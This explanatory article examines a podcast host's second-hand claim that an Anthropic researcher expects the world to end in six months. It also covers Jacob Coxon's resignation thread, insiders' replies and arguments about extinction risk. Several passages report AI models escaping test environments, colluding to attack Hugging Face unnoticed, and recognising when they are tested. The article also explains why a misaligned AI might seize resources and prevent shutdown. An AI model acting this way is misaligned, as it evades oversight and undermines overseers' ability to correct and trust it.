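# Michael Arrington's Delphi Podcast interview and the claim that an Anthropic researcher expects the world to end in six months

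## The podcast, the speakers and the terms

On 9 October 2026 the Delphi Podcast, the interview show of the investment firm Delphi Ventures, released a conversation with Michael Arrington, who founded the technology news site TechCrunch. In it, the host, Tommy Shaughnessy, described a dinner with an unnamed researcher from the AI company Anthropic. According to Shaughnessy, the researcher said he was "enjoying my last six months" and that most of his colleagues thought the same. Arrington asked whether the researcher was joking.

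The six-month remark is therefore a podcast host's second-hand account of what another man told him in private. It came a month after Coxon's thread, the posts on X of 8 September 2026 in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Some people call the thread a letter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Neither Arrington nor Shaughnessy works at a frontier lab. Both are investors who made their recent careers in cryptocurrency.

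### Michael Arrington

According to the Computer History Museum's *Michael Arrington*, Arrington began his career as a corporate and securities lawyer at O'Melveny & Myers and Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, where his clients included Netscape, Pixar and Apple. He also co-wrote a book on initial public offerings, in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. The central document in an offering is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to buyers, and the company can be sued if it misleads them. Arrington therefore knew the rules for disclosing risks to shareholders long before any AI company had to follow them.

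Arrington left the law in 1999 for the start-up RealNames, then co-founded Achex, an online payments company that First Data bought in 2001 for $32 million. In June 2005 he started TechCrunch, which covered young technology companies when few newspapers did. By 2008 Time had put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in the world. AOL bought the site in 2010 for about $25 million.

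His investing grew out of the same contacts with founders. The biography he supplied for the Milken Institute's *Michael Arrington* lists early stakes in Uber, Airbnb and Airtable, and a venture firm, CrunchFund. In November 2017 he turned to cryptocurrency. Fortune (2017) reported the launch of his hedge fund, Arrington XRP Capital, which took its investors' money and paid them out in XRP, a digital currency closely tied to the software company Ripple. It was the first such fund to keep its accounts in a cryptocurrency instead of dollars or euros. The firm, now Arrington Capital, still concentrates on digital assets and "web3", a loose name for online services run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. In a 2023 press release, the firm said it had backed hundreds of start-ups.

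Arrington has spent some twenty years listening to founders describe the future in terms that suited them, first as a reporter and then as an investor with his own money at stake. It is unsurprising that he asked whether the researcher meant it. His background does not make him a technical authority on whether AI is dangerous.

### Tommy Shaughnessy and Delphi

Shaughnessy is a founding partner of Delphi Ventures. The firm belongs to a group that started in 2018 with Delphi Digital, which sold research to cryptocurrency funds and other institutions. Since 2019, Delphi Ventures has invested in "decentralized technologies", systems that run across many independent computers with no single company in charge. It invests only its own money, so the partners bear any losses themselves.

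The podcast developed alongside that business. Its tagline was "Conversations with Crypto Gigabrains", and most of the 479 episodes it had listed by June 2026 concern blockchains, tokens and trading. It carries a standing disclaimer that it may discuss tokens the host and his colleagues personally own. The podcast came to cover AI largely through crypto. Shaughnessy's guests included Ben Fielding of Gensyn, which builds decentralised infrastructure for machine learning, and Travis Good of Ambient, which offers a blockchain-based alternative to OpenAI. He also hosted the launch of Delphi Intelligence, the group's AI research arm, in the episode *José Macedo and Pondering Durian*.

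Three of Shaughnessy's co-founders explained the turn towards AI in a July podcast episode, Limitless' *Delphi Digital* (2025). Anil Lulla credited Shaughnessy, who "really was early to the AI trend". José Macedo said Delphi had made many investments where crypto and AI overlap, and he thought it had an advantage there. It had made only a couple in AI proper, where it was still learning, or "paying tuition". He hoped to speed up in another 12 to 24 months. The Arrington interview falls within that period, so Shaughnessy was speaking when his firm had hoped to be investing in AI faster.

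He had also taken a public position on the frontier labs as businesses. Unchained's *Happy 10th Anniversary!*, a newsletter from a cryptocurrency podcast, advertised an interview with him about why open-source AI was gaining ground, what that meant for the coming AI IPOs and how crypto might help fund the industry. Much of what people call open-source AI consists of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Shareholders in the frontier labs worry about these models because a company whose product others can nearly match for free may have no moat, meaning an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy.

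Doubts about Anthropic or OpenAI strengthen the case for decentralised AI, which helps part of Delphi's portfolio. Rules limiting who may train or release a powerful model would hurt the same portfolio. Shaughnessy therefore had some reason to enjoy an alarming story about a frontier lab and some reason to dislike the policies that such stories encourage. These interests do not make his account of the dinner false, but listeners should know about them.

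Shaughnessy had already discussed AI risk for more than an hour and a half in *Mike McCormick* (Shaughnessy, 2025), on 9 October 2025, a year to the day before the Arrington episode. McCormick had left venture capital to found Halcyon, which combines a charity with an investment fund and supports work on making advanced AI safe and secure. The two men covered whether to pause AI or build it as fast as possible, the race between the United States and China, and the idea that insurers could force safety standards on AI companies by pricing the risk. They also discussed what would follow the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across all intellectual work. One of the last segments is labelled "20% catastrophic risk & asteroid analogy". Shaughnessy had therefore heard a sober case for worry, with a probability attached, long before anyone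 told him over dinner to expect the end in six months.

### Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company in 2021, and safety has been its stated purpose from the start. Anthropic reasons that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that the world is better off if developers who take the dangers seriously are among the leaders. In a June interview for Bloomberg, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (Chang, 2026), the Amodeis discussed how they meant to put safety first while competing with other developers, as well as their disputes with the Pentagon. By then Anthropic's revenue from business customers had overtaken OpenAI's, and both companies had filed confidentially for IPOs, as The Information's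 *Inside OpenAI’s IPO Filing, Former SpaceX Engineer on IPO* (2026) reported. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was still preparing its IPO.

Arrington and Shaughnessy work in the cryptocurrency industry, where Anthropic's products had already caused some discomfort. According to Unchained, a Claude model found a four-year-old flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that several expert audits had missed. An attacker could have used the flaw to counterfeit unlimited coins, and its discovery forced an emergency repair.

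When a company sells a technology and also calls it dangerous, some critics ask why it keeps building it. Others suspect that the warnings serve the business, because safety rules that only a rich company can afford to follow would keep smaller competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve the established firms they are meant to restrain. Investors in start-ups or open-weight models have particular reason to watch for it.

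### Why some researchers think AI could kill everyone

The fear that AI will lead to catastrophe is older than the AI companies. *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode, traces it to the Extropians of the 1980s, who were extreme optimists about technology. Some of their heirs came to dread the future they had looked forward to, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a pivotal part in that change. Two of the episode's guests, Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, are well-known advocates of the view today and want a worldwide halt to the AI race. "Doomer" is a half-mocking word for people who hold this view.

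Their argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would need to be better than people at the skills they use to run the world, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, but it wouldn't need a body or feelings. Because software is easy to copy, whoever had one superintelligence could soon have many, limited mainly by the supply of computers to run them.

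Being outclassed would matter less if developers could be sure of what the system was trying to do. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and no reliable method exists. The difficulty comes from how models are trained. Instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, developers give it huge numbers of examples and tasks, score its output, and let an algorithm adjust billions of internal numbers to raise the score. The model then does well on the kinds of task it met in training, for reasons that nobody specified and nobody can yet determine from those numbers. Soares and Leahy call this the black box problem. A model may score well because it has acquired the aims its developers had in mind, or because it has learned what its examiners like to see. Both kinds of model would look alike in every test of that kind, but the second could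 behave quite differently once it was free to act without an examiner. Interpretability research, which Shaughnessy and McCormick also discussed, tries to tell such cases apart by working out what the internal numbers do.

A chatbot with slightly wrong aims is a nuisance. The argument that a superintelligence with wrong aims could cause extinction starts from the observation that more money, energy and computing power make almost any goal easier to reach, while being switched off almost never does. Such a system would therefore have reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering, whatever its aims were. On this account, it would kill people without hating them, much as a builder clearing land kills the animals in a forest.

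Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by watching them fail and fixing the faults, as they did with aircraft. Those who expect extinction doubt that there would be time to do this with AI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which can then do further research. In *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?*, an interview for the magazine Reason with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Gillespie (2026) describes the end point as an AI's "ability to build itself without human input". Anthropic treats this as a real possibility. The Information's *SpaceX’s Quiet CFO Ahead of Wild IPO* (2026) discussed Anthropic's public alarm about it on 8 June, a day before the same show discussed the company's IPO filing.

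Some arithmetic shows why the feedback matters. Suppose that an AI system needs twelve months to design a successor that does research twice as fast, and that every successor repeats the feat. The second round takes six months, the third takes three, the fourth six weeks, and so on. Added together, all the rounds that could ever follow fit inside 24 months:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24

Real research would not run on forever like this, but the sum explains how somebody can believe that very large changes might fit into a very short time. The belief depends on the rounds continuing to shrink. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if experiments have to wait for scarce chips, the rounds stop shrinking and the total has no such limit. To judge how close AI is to doing research by itself, people often look at a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would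 need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

Many people who know the field reject the conclusion. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview published the day before the Arrington episode appeared, Kaplan disputed it and gave his own view of where the real risks lie. The argument concerns what would happen if companies built a superintelligence before anyone had solved alignment, and it gives no date. Someone could accept every step and still expect the danger in 2050. The six-month remark requires a further forecast that recursive self-improvement has started or is about to, that it will run fast, and that nobody will stop it.

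## September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and warned of extinction

A month before Shaughnessy told his story about the dinner, an Anthropic researcher publicly warned of extinction under his own name. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X late on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry.

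People who mention an October 2026 open letter by Coxon probably mean this thread. Staff at the frontier labs signed a separate open letter in July 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

### What the thread claimed

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic in his opening post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quoted his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. Coxon was criticizing the reasoning on which Anthropic was founded.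 Any lab that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason the same way, and if all of them do, they will all develop AI faster.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing ahead. Stanciuc reads Coxon as thinking that the safety work at both companies was real but too weak for the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. "Irresponsible" was therefore mostly a judgement on the race, and only slightly a report of what he had seen people do.

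He next accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning recursive self-improvement. He predicted systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire "real power and resources". His only support was the progress everyone had already seen and his own claim that it was not slowing.

Some public evidence pointed the same way. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, recalled that several OpenAI models had worked together to escape a secure testing space and attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that the models' developers had failed to notice. Models at Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of test environments. On the day of the thread, Nolan noted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly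 more powerful than its best public one. These events show that the models could already do some harm nobody had asked for and that the companies were still developing more powerful ones, but not that superintelligence was close.

Most headlines used a sentence from the third post, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was no "marketing stunt". He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press and then told him in private that they were afraid. This is a claim about what other people believe, so it could be true even if those people are wrong about AI. Of his claims, it is the one his colleagues were best able to confirm or deny.

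In later posts, Coxon wrote about what should happen. The technology blogger paddo (2026) went through them by number in *I Agree With Jacob*. In the fifth, Coxon wrote that nobody should launch the endgame "from a private company's Slack" (a workplace chat program). In the sixth, he said a solution might need costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He also urged other researchers to rethink their work and consider using the moment "to call for different conditions".

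### What a pretraining researcher was placed to know

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, and usually the one that uses the most computing power. Researchers feed the model an enormous body of text and score it on how well it predicts the next fragment of a word. Grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason all help with this task, so the model acquires them along the way. The resulting model is capable but has no settled character, and will continue the text it is given whether it is a recipe or a threat. Other teams then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, and much alignment work happens at that stage.

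People in pretraining choose the data, design the network and run small experiments to predict how a much larger network will perform. They often know months before the public how good the next model is likely to be. Coxon was therefore well placed to say that progress was not slowing, but less so to judge whether alignment methods would work in a far more capable system, since that was other people's job. He did use the models, and told Axios that they recognise when someone is testing them and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If that is right, a model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test.

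Coxon did not need technical expertise to hear his colleagues' private fears. He only had to be around them, and how long he was at Anthropic was later disputed.

### How far it spread

The opening post had more than 100 million views on X by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. The third post, with the line about the end of the decade, had 24.1 million on 10 September, when the news site Zeteo reproduced it in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) put the overnight audience at more than 100 million people, which is an overstatement because X counts views and one person can view a post more than once.

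Even so, nothing like it had happened before. Lichtenberg compared it with Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post, which warned that "the world is in peril" when he quit Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about a million. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate far better known than any of them, had left Google in 2023 to give much the same warning.

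Lichtenberg's explanation is mainly about the audience. By September many Americans were already angry about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. He also drew on the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the view count is no reason to believe Coxon over Sharma or Hinton.

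paddo gave more weight to the replies from inside the labs, and borrowed the term "preference cascade" from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, people who already hold a view in private start to admit it once they see others doing so. The two explanations fit together, but they have different implications. A stranger who became frightened because the post was everywhere adds nothing to the evidence. An employee who admits to a fear that he already had does add something, at least about what employees think.

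Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had already been working on one.

### Hubinger and the other insiders

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes after Coxon's third post that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to have one. By 10 September, his reply had 40.2 million views on X, many more than the post he was answering.

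Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Some retellings missed this difference, including a summary by paddo that gave Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade". Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is roughly 1% a year, which is far from expecting the world to end in six months. But the risk need not be even, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 would put most of it after that date.

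Hubinger published no calculation for this figure, and there is no record of past cases to check it against. It is the personal judgement of someone who works on the problem every day. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But the survey set no time limit, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the matching 10% suggests.

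Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote his own thread in a personal capacity. He said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also reported that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which suggests that the fear did not come from ignorance of the models. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

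Zeteo collected nine such statements, including Coxon's. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers" and said that no viable scientific plan yet existed for the risks of recursive self-improvement. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. He wrote that his job had been to work out how to stop that. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, but he saw several ways for AI to go badly and thought humanity would need luck to avoid them all at the current "frankly terrifying pace".

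A day before Coxon spoke up, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Together, these people confirm much of the third post. Some people at Anthropic seriously fear extinction, including some of the staff who know most about alignment, and so do people at other labs. It is much less clear how common this fear is. The people who replied chose to do so, and an employee who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had little reason to contradict him in front of 100 million readers. Nine people are also too few to show what thousands of employees believe. The July letter has far more signatures, but a person can want tools for slowing AI down without expecting it to kill anyone.

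### Anthropic's response

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately commented to the news agencies. Anthropic later told CBS that few companies in the industry had stronger safeguards, a statement that paddo called boilerplate. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fuller answer. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, the essay opened with two of Coxon's worries, recursive self-improvement ("including at Anthropic") and the attack on Hugging Face. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on that progress. Coxon also wanted the decision taken out of private hands, but under the essay's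 plan Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh on one point, since Amodei had for some time been asking for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release, which would take part of the decision away from companies like his. But it is fair to say that he accepted Coxon's account of the danger and kept the policy that Coxon had resigned over.

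### The objections

Two days after Coxon's thread, Forlini (2026) complained in the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the thread was vague and offered neither proof nor a remedy. Coxon named no project to shut down, law to pass or leader who should resign, and he published no emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

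Forlini overlooked the remedy in the sixth post, a temporary ban. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) also mentions the ban and calls it drastic. Still, Coxon left out nearly everything a legislator would need, including who would enforce the ban, how long it would last, and what would count as improving a model. The complaint about proof is stronger. Hubinger and Marks could vouch for what people at Anthropic believe, but nobody identified a specific act of negligence, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. A reader who took "neither company is acting responsibly" to mean that he had witnessed misconduct there would have been misled.

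*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, suggested that he could have done more good by raising his concerns from within, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. But if his colleagues already understood the danger and carried on because of the race, as Coxon's account of the company suggests, one more worried employee would not have changed much.

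Others thought Coxon had been at Anthropic too briefly to know. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply Osterhout (2026) reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months, two short of the six he needed to own his shares. paddo repeated both the four-month figure and a report that he had joined in July, which would make it about two months. By any of these figures, he spent most of his three years at OpenAI, so the phrase "at both OpenAI and Anthropic" made his time at Anthropic sound longer than it was. The objection weakens his comparison of the two companies' cultures more than his claim about Anthropic's private fears, which Hubinger and Marks supported independently.

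The most popular objection was that talk of doom is advertising, because warning that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called such warnings a tried-and-true way for the industry to "build market hype" and influence regulation, and said that they terrorise the public. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed to the timing, as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

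"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios, since he had left before any of his equity vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could still profit if frightening people raises the price of AI companies in general. But he also called both companies irresponsible and raised the idea of banning improvements to their products, which would be an odd way to promote them. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo wondered whether he would say so once Anthropic's shares were on sale.

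The publicity was certainly planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts devoted to AI policy shared it within a quarter of an hour. paddo interpreted this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets the story early and agrees to hold it. The planning suggests that Coxon wanted to be heard, but it offers little evidence about whether Anthropic benefited.

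Marketing also doesn't explain how old the fear is. Benthall himself noted that the fear had helped motivate many founders of the AI labs, and the AI Impacts survey found it among machine learning researchers before ChatGPT was released. A company may well exploit a fear that its staff sincerely hold. That would be a reason to distrust its press releases, but it wouldn't settle whether the staff are right.

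Some critics addressed that question directly. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and referred readers to a rebuttal by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies. Hamiel blamed the atmosphere inside the labs for Coxon's views. That atmosphere might explain how someone came to hold a false belief, but it cannot show that the belief is false.

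Benthall's criticism was more exact. He used a standard formula in which risk is the product of three things:

R = H × E × V

H is the hazard, the probability of the harmful event. E is the exposure, the value of what the event could harm, and V is the vulnerability, how badly the event would damage it. For extinction, V is 1 and E is at least the eight billion people now alive. A hazard of 10% then gives an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a hazard of one in 100,000 still gives 80,000. Because E is so large, almost any value of H makes the risk sound enormous, and the whole dispute is about H. Benthall objected that "AI" is too loose a word to name a hazard. Until somebody says which system does what to whom, there is no definite event to assign a probability to.

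The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, focused on the date in Coxon's warning. Coxon had written that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and people who repeated this as though he had named the year of the end had changed his meaning. To predict extinction by 2030, a forecaster has to argue that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will then eliminate humanity. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. Davila Montenegro warned against trusting a figure reached by multiplying guesses, because the uncertainties may be linked. A system capable enough to make the first step likely might make the other three likely as well, and the true figure could then be close to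 50%.

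## 9 October 2026, when the six-month remark was made

On the episode, Shaughnessy told Arrington that a researcher from Anthropic had come to dinner at his home. The researcher said he was "enjoying my last six months" and that "most people in Anthropic" thought the same. Arrington asked whether this was a joke, and Shaughnessy said it was not. He added that the researcher was the only person from a leading lab he had spoken with in person.

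The wording comes from a report the news site RuntimeWire published the same day, not from a transcript of the episode or a post by Shaughnessy. RuntimeWire seems to be the only outlet that covered the exchange, so there is no second account to compare with it. This matters because the meaning of five words can depend on a pause, a laugh or the sentence before them.

Only the two short phrases are quotations, and both are Shaughnessy's version of what his guest said. Neither contains the word "world", "AI" or "die". RuntimeWire added "the world" in its headline. Coxon's thread had appeared a month earlier, so anyone who heard that an Anthropic researcher was enjoying his last six months would naturally think of extinction. Shaughnessy's answer to Arrington suggests that he took the remark as something grave, but the guest could have been serious about something other than extinction.

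### What might end after six months

Taken literally, the remark means the researcher expected to die within six months, along with everyone else. This reading fits both the word "my" and the claim about his colleagues, since they are unlikely to all be ill.

He may have meant something short of extinction. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that some of them mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Someone who expected a collapse and hoped to survive it could still say he had six months of decent life left.

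He may instead have meant that recursive self-improvement would begin in six months. Once it begins, people may lose the ability to predict or steer what happens, so a researcher could regard the months before it as the last in which human decisions matter much. Any deaths might come years later. This reading deserves nearly as much weight as the literal one, because recursive self-improvement is what his colleagues say they fear. The technology site TechSpot reported that Hubinger, after replying to Coxon, added that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

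The researcher could also have been talking about his job. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. The company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, could do the work of its entry-level researchers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation group METR, notes that Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace those researchers. Still, employees asked whether a model can do a colleague's work have good reason to wonder how long their own careers will last.

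Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some employees may have intended to leave once they could sell theirs. The researcher might have meant that he was planning to leave too. But then Arrington's question and Shaughnessy's answer would make little sense, since people don't usually ask whether someone is joking about changing jobs. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the idea that he expected AI to take his job.

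Finally, the remark may have described an attitude more than a forecast. A person who thinks there is a modest chance of disaster soon may decide to enjoy himself in case it comes, and may sound much more certain than he is when he says so.

The choice between these readings affects how believable the rest of the story is. Someone who takes "last six months" in its most dramatic sense also has to accept that most people at Anthropic expected to be dead within months, which is much harder to believe than that most of them expected AI to change their work beyond recognition.

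It is also unclear when the six months began, because the dinner took place on an unknown date before the episode's release. The period would end in early April 2027 if the dinner was just before the release, or in January 2027 if it was in July.

### From the dinner to the headline

The researcher was talking to an investor in a private home, presumably without expecting to be quoted on a podcast, and that probably made him franker. Staff who write publicly sometimes take precautions. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he mentioned that he had shown the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Nobody checks a remark over dinner in this way. But people are also more careless in private. They exaggerate or try out a line to see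 how others react, and those who work on a frightening problem every day may joke about it half sincerely, in which case there is no clear answer to whether they were joking.

In Shaughnessy's account, the researcher gave no reason for the figure of six months. He may have had one that he could not share. Employees of frontier labs sign confidentiality agreements, and a researcher who had seen something alarming in an unreleased model would have broken his by describing it to an outside investor. The missing reason is therefore weak evidence that he had none, but without it other people can judge the claim only by how confident he was.

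Shaughnessy then had to remember what he had heard. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee's memoir covering October 2022 to May 2023, illustrates the difficulty. Ivan Vendrov warned that he had written down very little at the time and was giving the gist of conversations instead of the exact words. He added that his account leaned towards emotionally intense moments, partly because they are easier to remember clearly. An alarming sentence at dinner is such a moment, and the host may remember it well but forget the half-hour of talk that explained it.

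He also had to make the story work on air. The Delphi Podcast tends to emphasize large stakes. Its description of an earlier episode, on whether quantum computers could break Bitcoin's security, calls them an "existential threat" to the currency. A host with that habit could make a dinner guest sound more definite than he was just by leaving out a "maybe".

Shaughnessy is the best available witness to whether the researcher was joking, because he saw the man's face and heard his voice. But he had never spoken in person with anyone else from a leading lab, so he had little basis for judging whether the remark expressed a settled belief or was just how such people ordinarily talk. A host who had met twenty of them might have recognised it as common gallows humour, or might have been more alarmed because none of the others talked like that.

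Arrington asked whether it was a joke, which was the only check he could make on the spot. It would have been more useful to ask what would happen after six months, but only the researcher could have answered that. RuntimeWire then turned the spoken anecdote into a written report. Someone who read only the headline could easily believe that the researcher had made a public prediction, or that Arrington had heard it from him directly.

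Even so, it is fairly likely that a researcher said something close to the quoted words. Shaughnessy told the story under his own name, about a guest who could contradict him, and after September it is hardly surprising that Anthropic has a deeply pessimistic researcher. It is much more doubtful that the researcher believed the words literally, and the anecdote is almost no evidence of whether he was right.

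For Shaughnessy, the dinner was quite strong evidence that the belief is common, assuming the one Anthropic researcher he had met was a random choice. If one researcher in a hundred thinks the world will end within six months, his chance of meeting a believer was 1%, compared with more than 50% if most researchers think so.

The public is in a different position. Investors, journalists and friends often have dinner with people from Anthropic, and they don't go on podcasts to report that the guest was mildly optimistic. If there had been 200 such dinners and only one researcher in a hundred held the belief, about two dinners would still have produced a story like Shaughnessy's, and people would repeat those stories. The public would therefore be likely to hear a single striking anecdote whether the belief is common or rare.

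The writer Cal Newport recalled hearing a similar story in 2023, also at second hand, about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was "just months away" from runaway recursive self-improvement. The months passed and it didn't happen. That failed forecast does not refute one made three years later with far more capable models, but it shows that someone who has worked at a frontier lab can be certain about the next few months and still be wrong.

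### Whether most people at Anthropic think so

No published survey appears to have asked Anthropic's staff whether or when they expect AI to kill everyone. The survey of 16 employees that METR described was about whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. It was eight months old by the time of the podcast, and Anthropic had since released stronger models.

More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Such widespread unease makes it easier to believe that many people at Anthropic are frightened. But the respondents were AI researchers in general and, like the signatories of the July letter, they may not expect a catastrophe at all, let alone one within months.

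The claim about "most people in Anthropic" can therefore be judged only by what individuals have said. Of the employees who publicly backed Coxon, Samuel Marks came closest to describing his colleagues as a group. He wrote in his thread that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that this could happen "in the next few years". He also said that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely, which was why he had signed the July open letter on pacing.

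Marks's account supports part of what the dinner guest said. If he is right, fear of extinction is ordinary at companies like Anthropic. But people who want more time to make AI safe presumably think it could still help. Marks also reported greater concern among senior staff, so opinion within the company varies. He said the plan for alignment, "insofar as there is a plan", is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. That plan spans several generations of models, which could fit into six months if recursive self-improvement were very fast, so it does not contradict the dinner guest outright. But nothing in Marks's thread suggests that he was working to such a schedule.

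Reporters had talked to many more people than Shaughnessy had. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said on 9 September that its journalists had spent months speaking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked". But it also said that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat". Axios understood insiders to fear that recursive self-improvement would soon begin. If most of Anthropic had expected the end by the following spring, it is hard to see how journalists with dozens of sources could have missed it. They may have heard the more careful version that people keep for the press, as Coxon suggested, but dozens of guarded conversations are still better evidence of what most of Anthropic believed than one unguarded conversation.

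Vendrov's memoir describes a lunch conversation that bears on the dinner guest's claim. Somebody said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk" (existential risk, the danger of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster). Vendrov's teammate replied that he wasn't sure, and that some of them were there because they thought the technology was "really cool" and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

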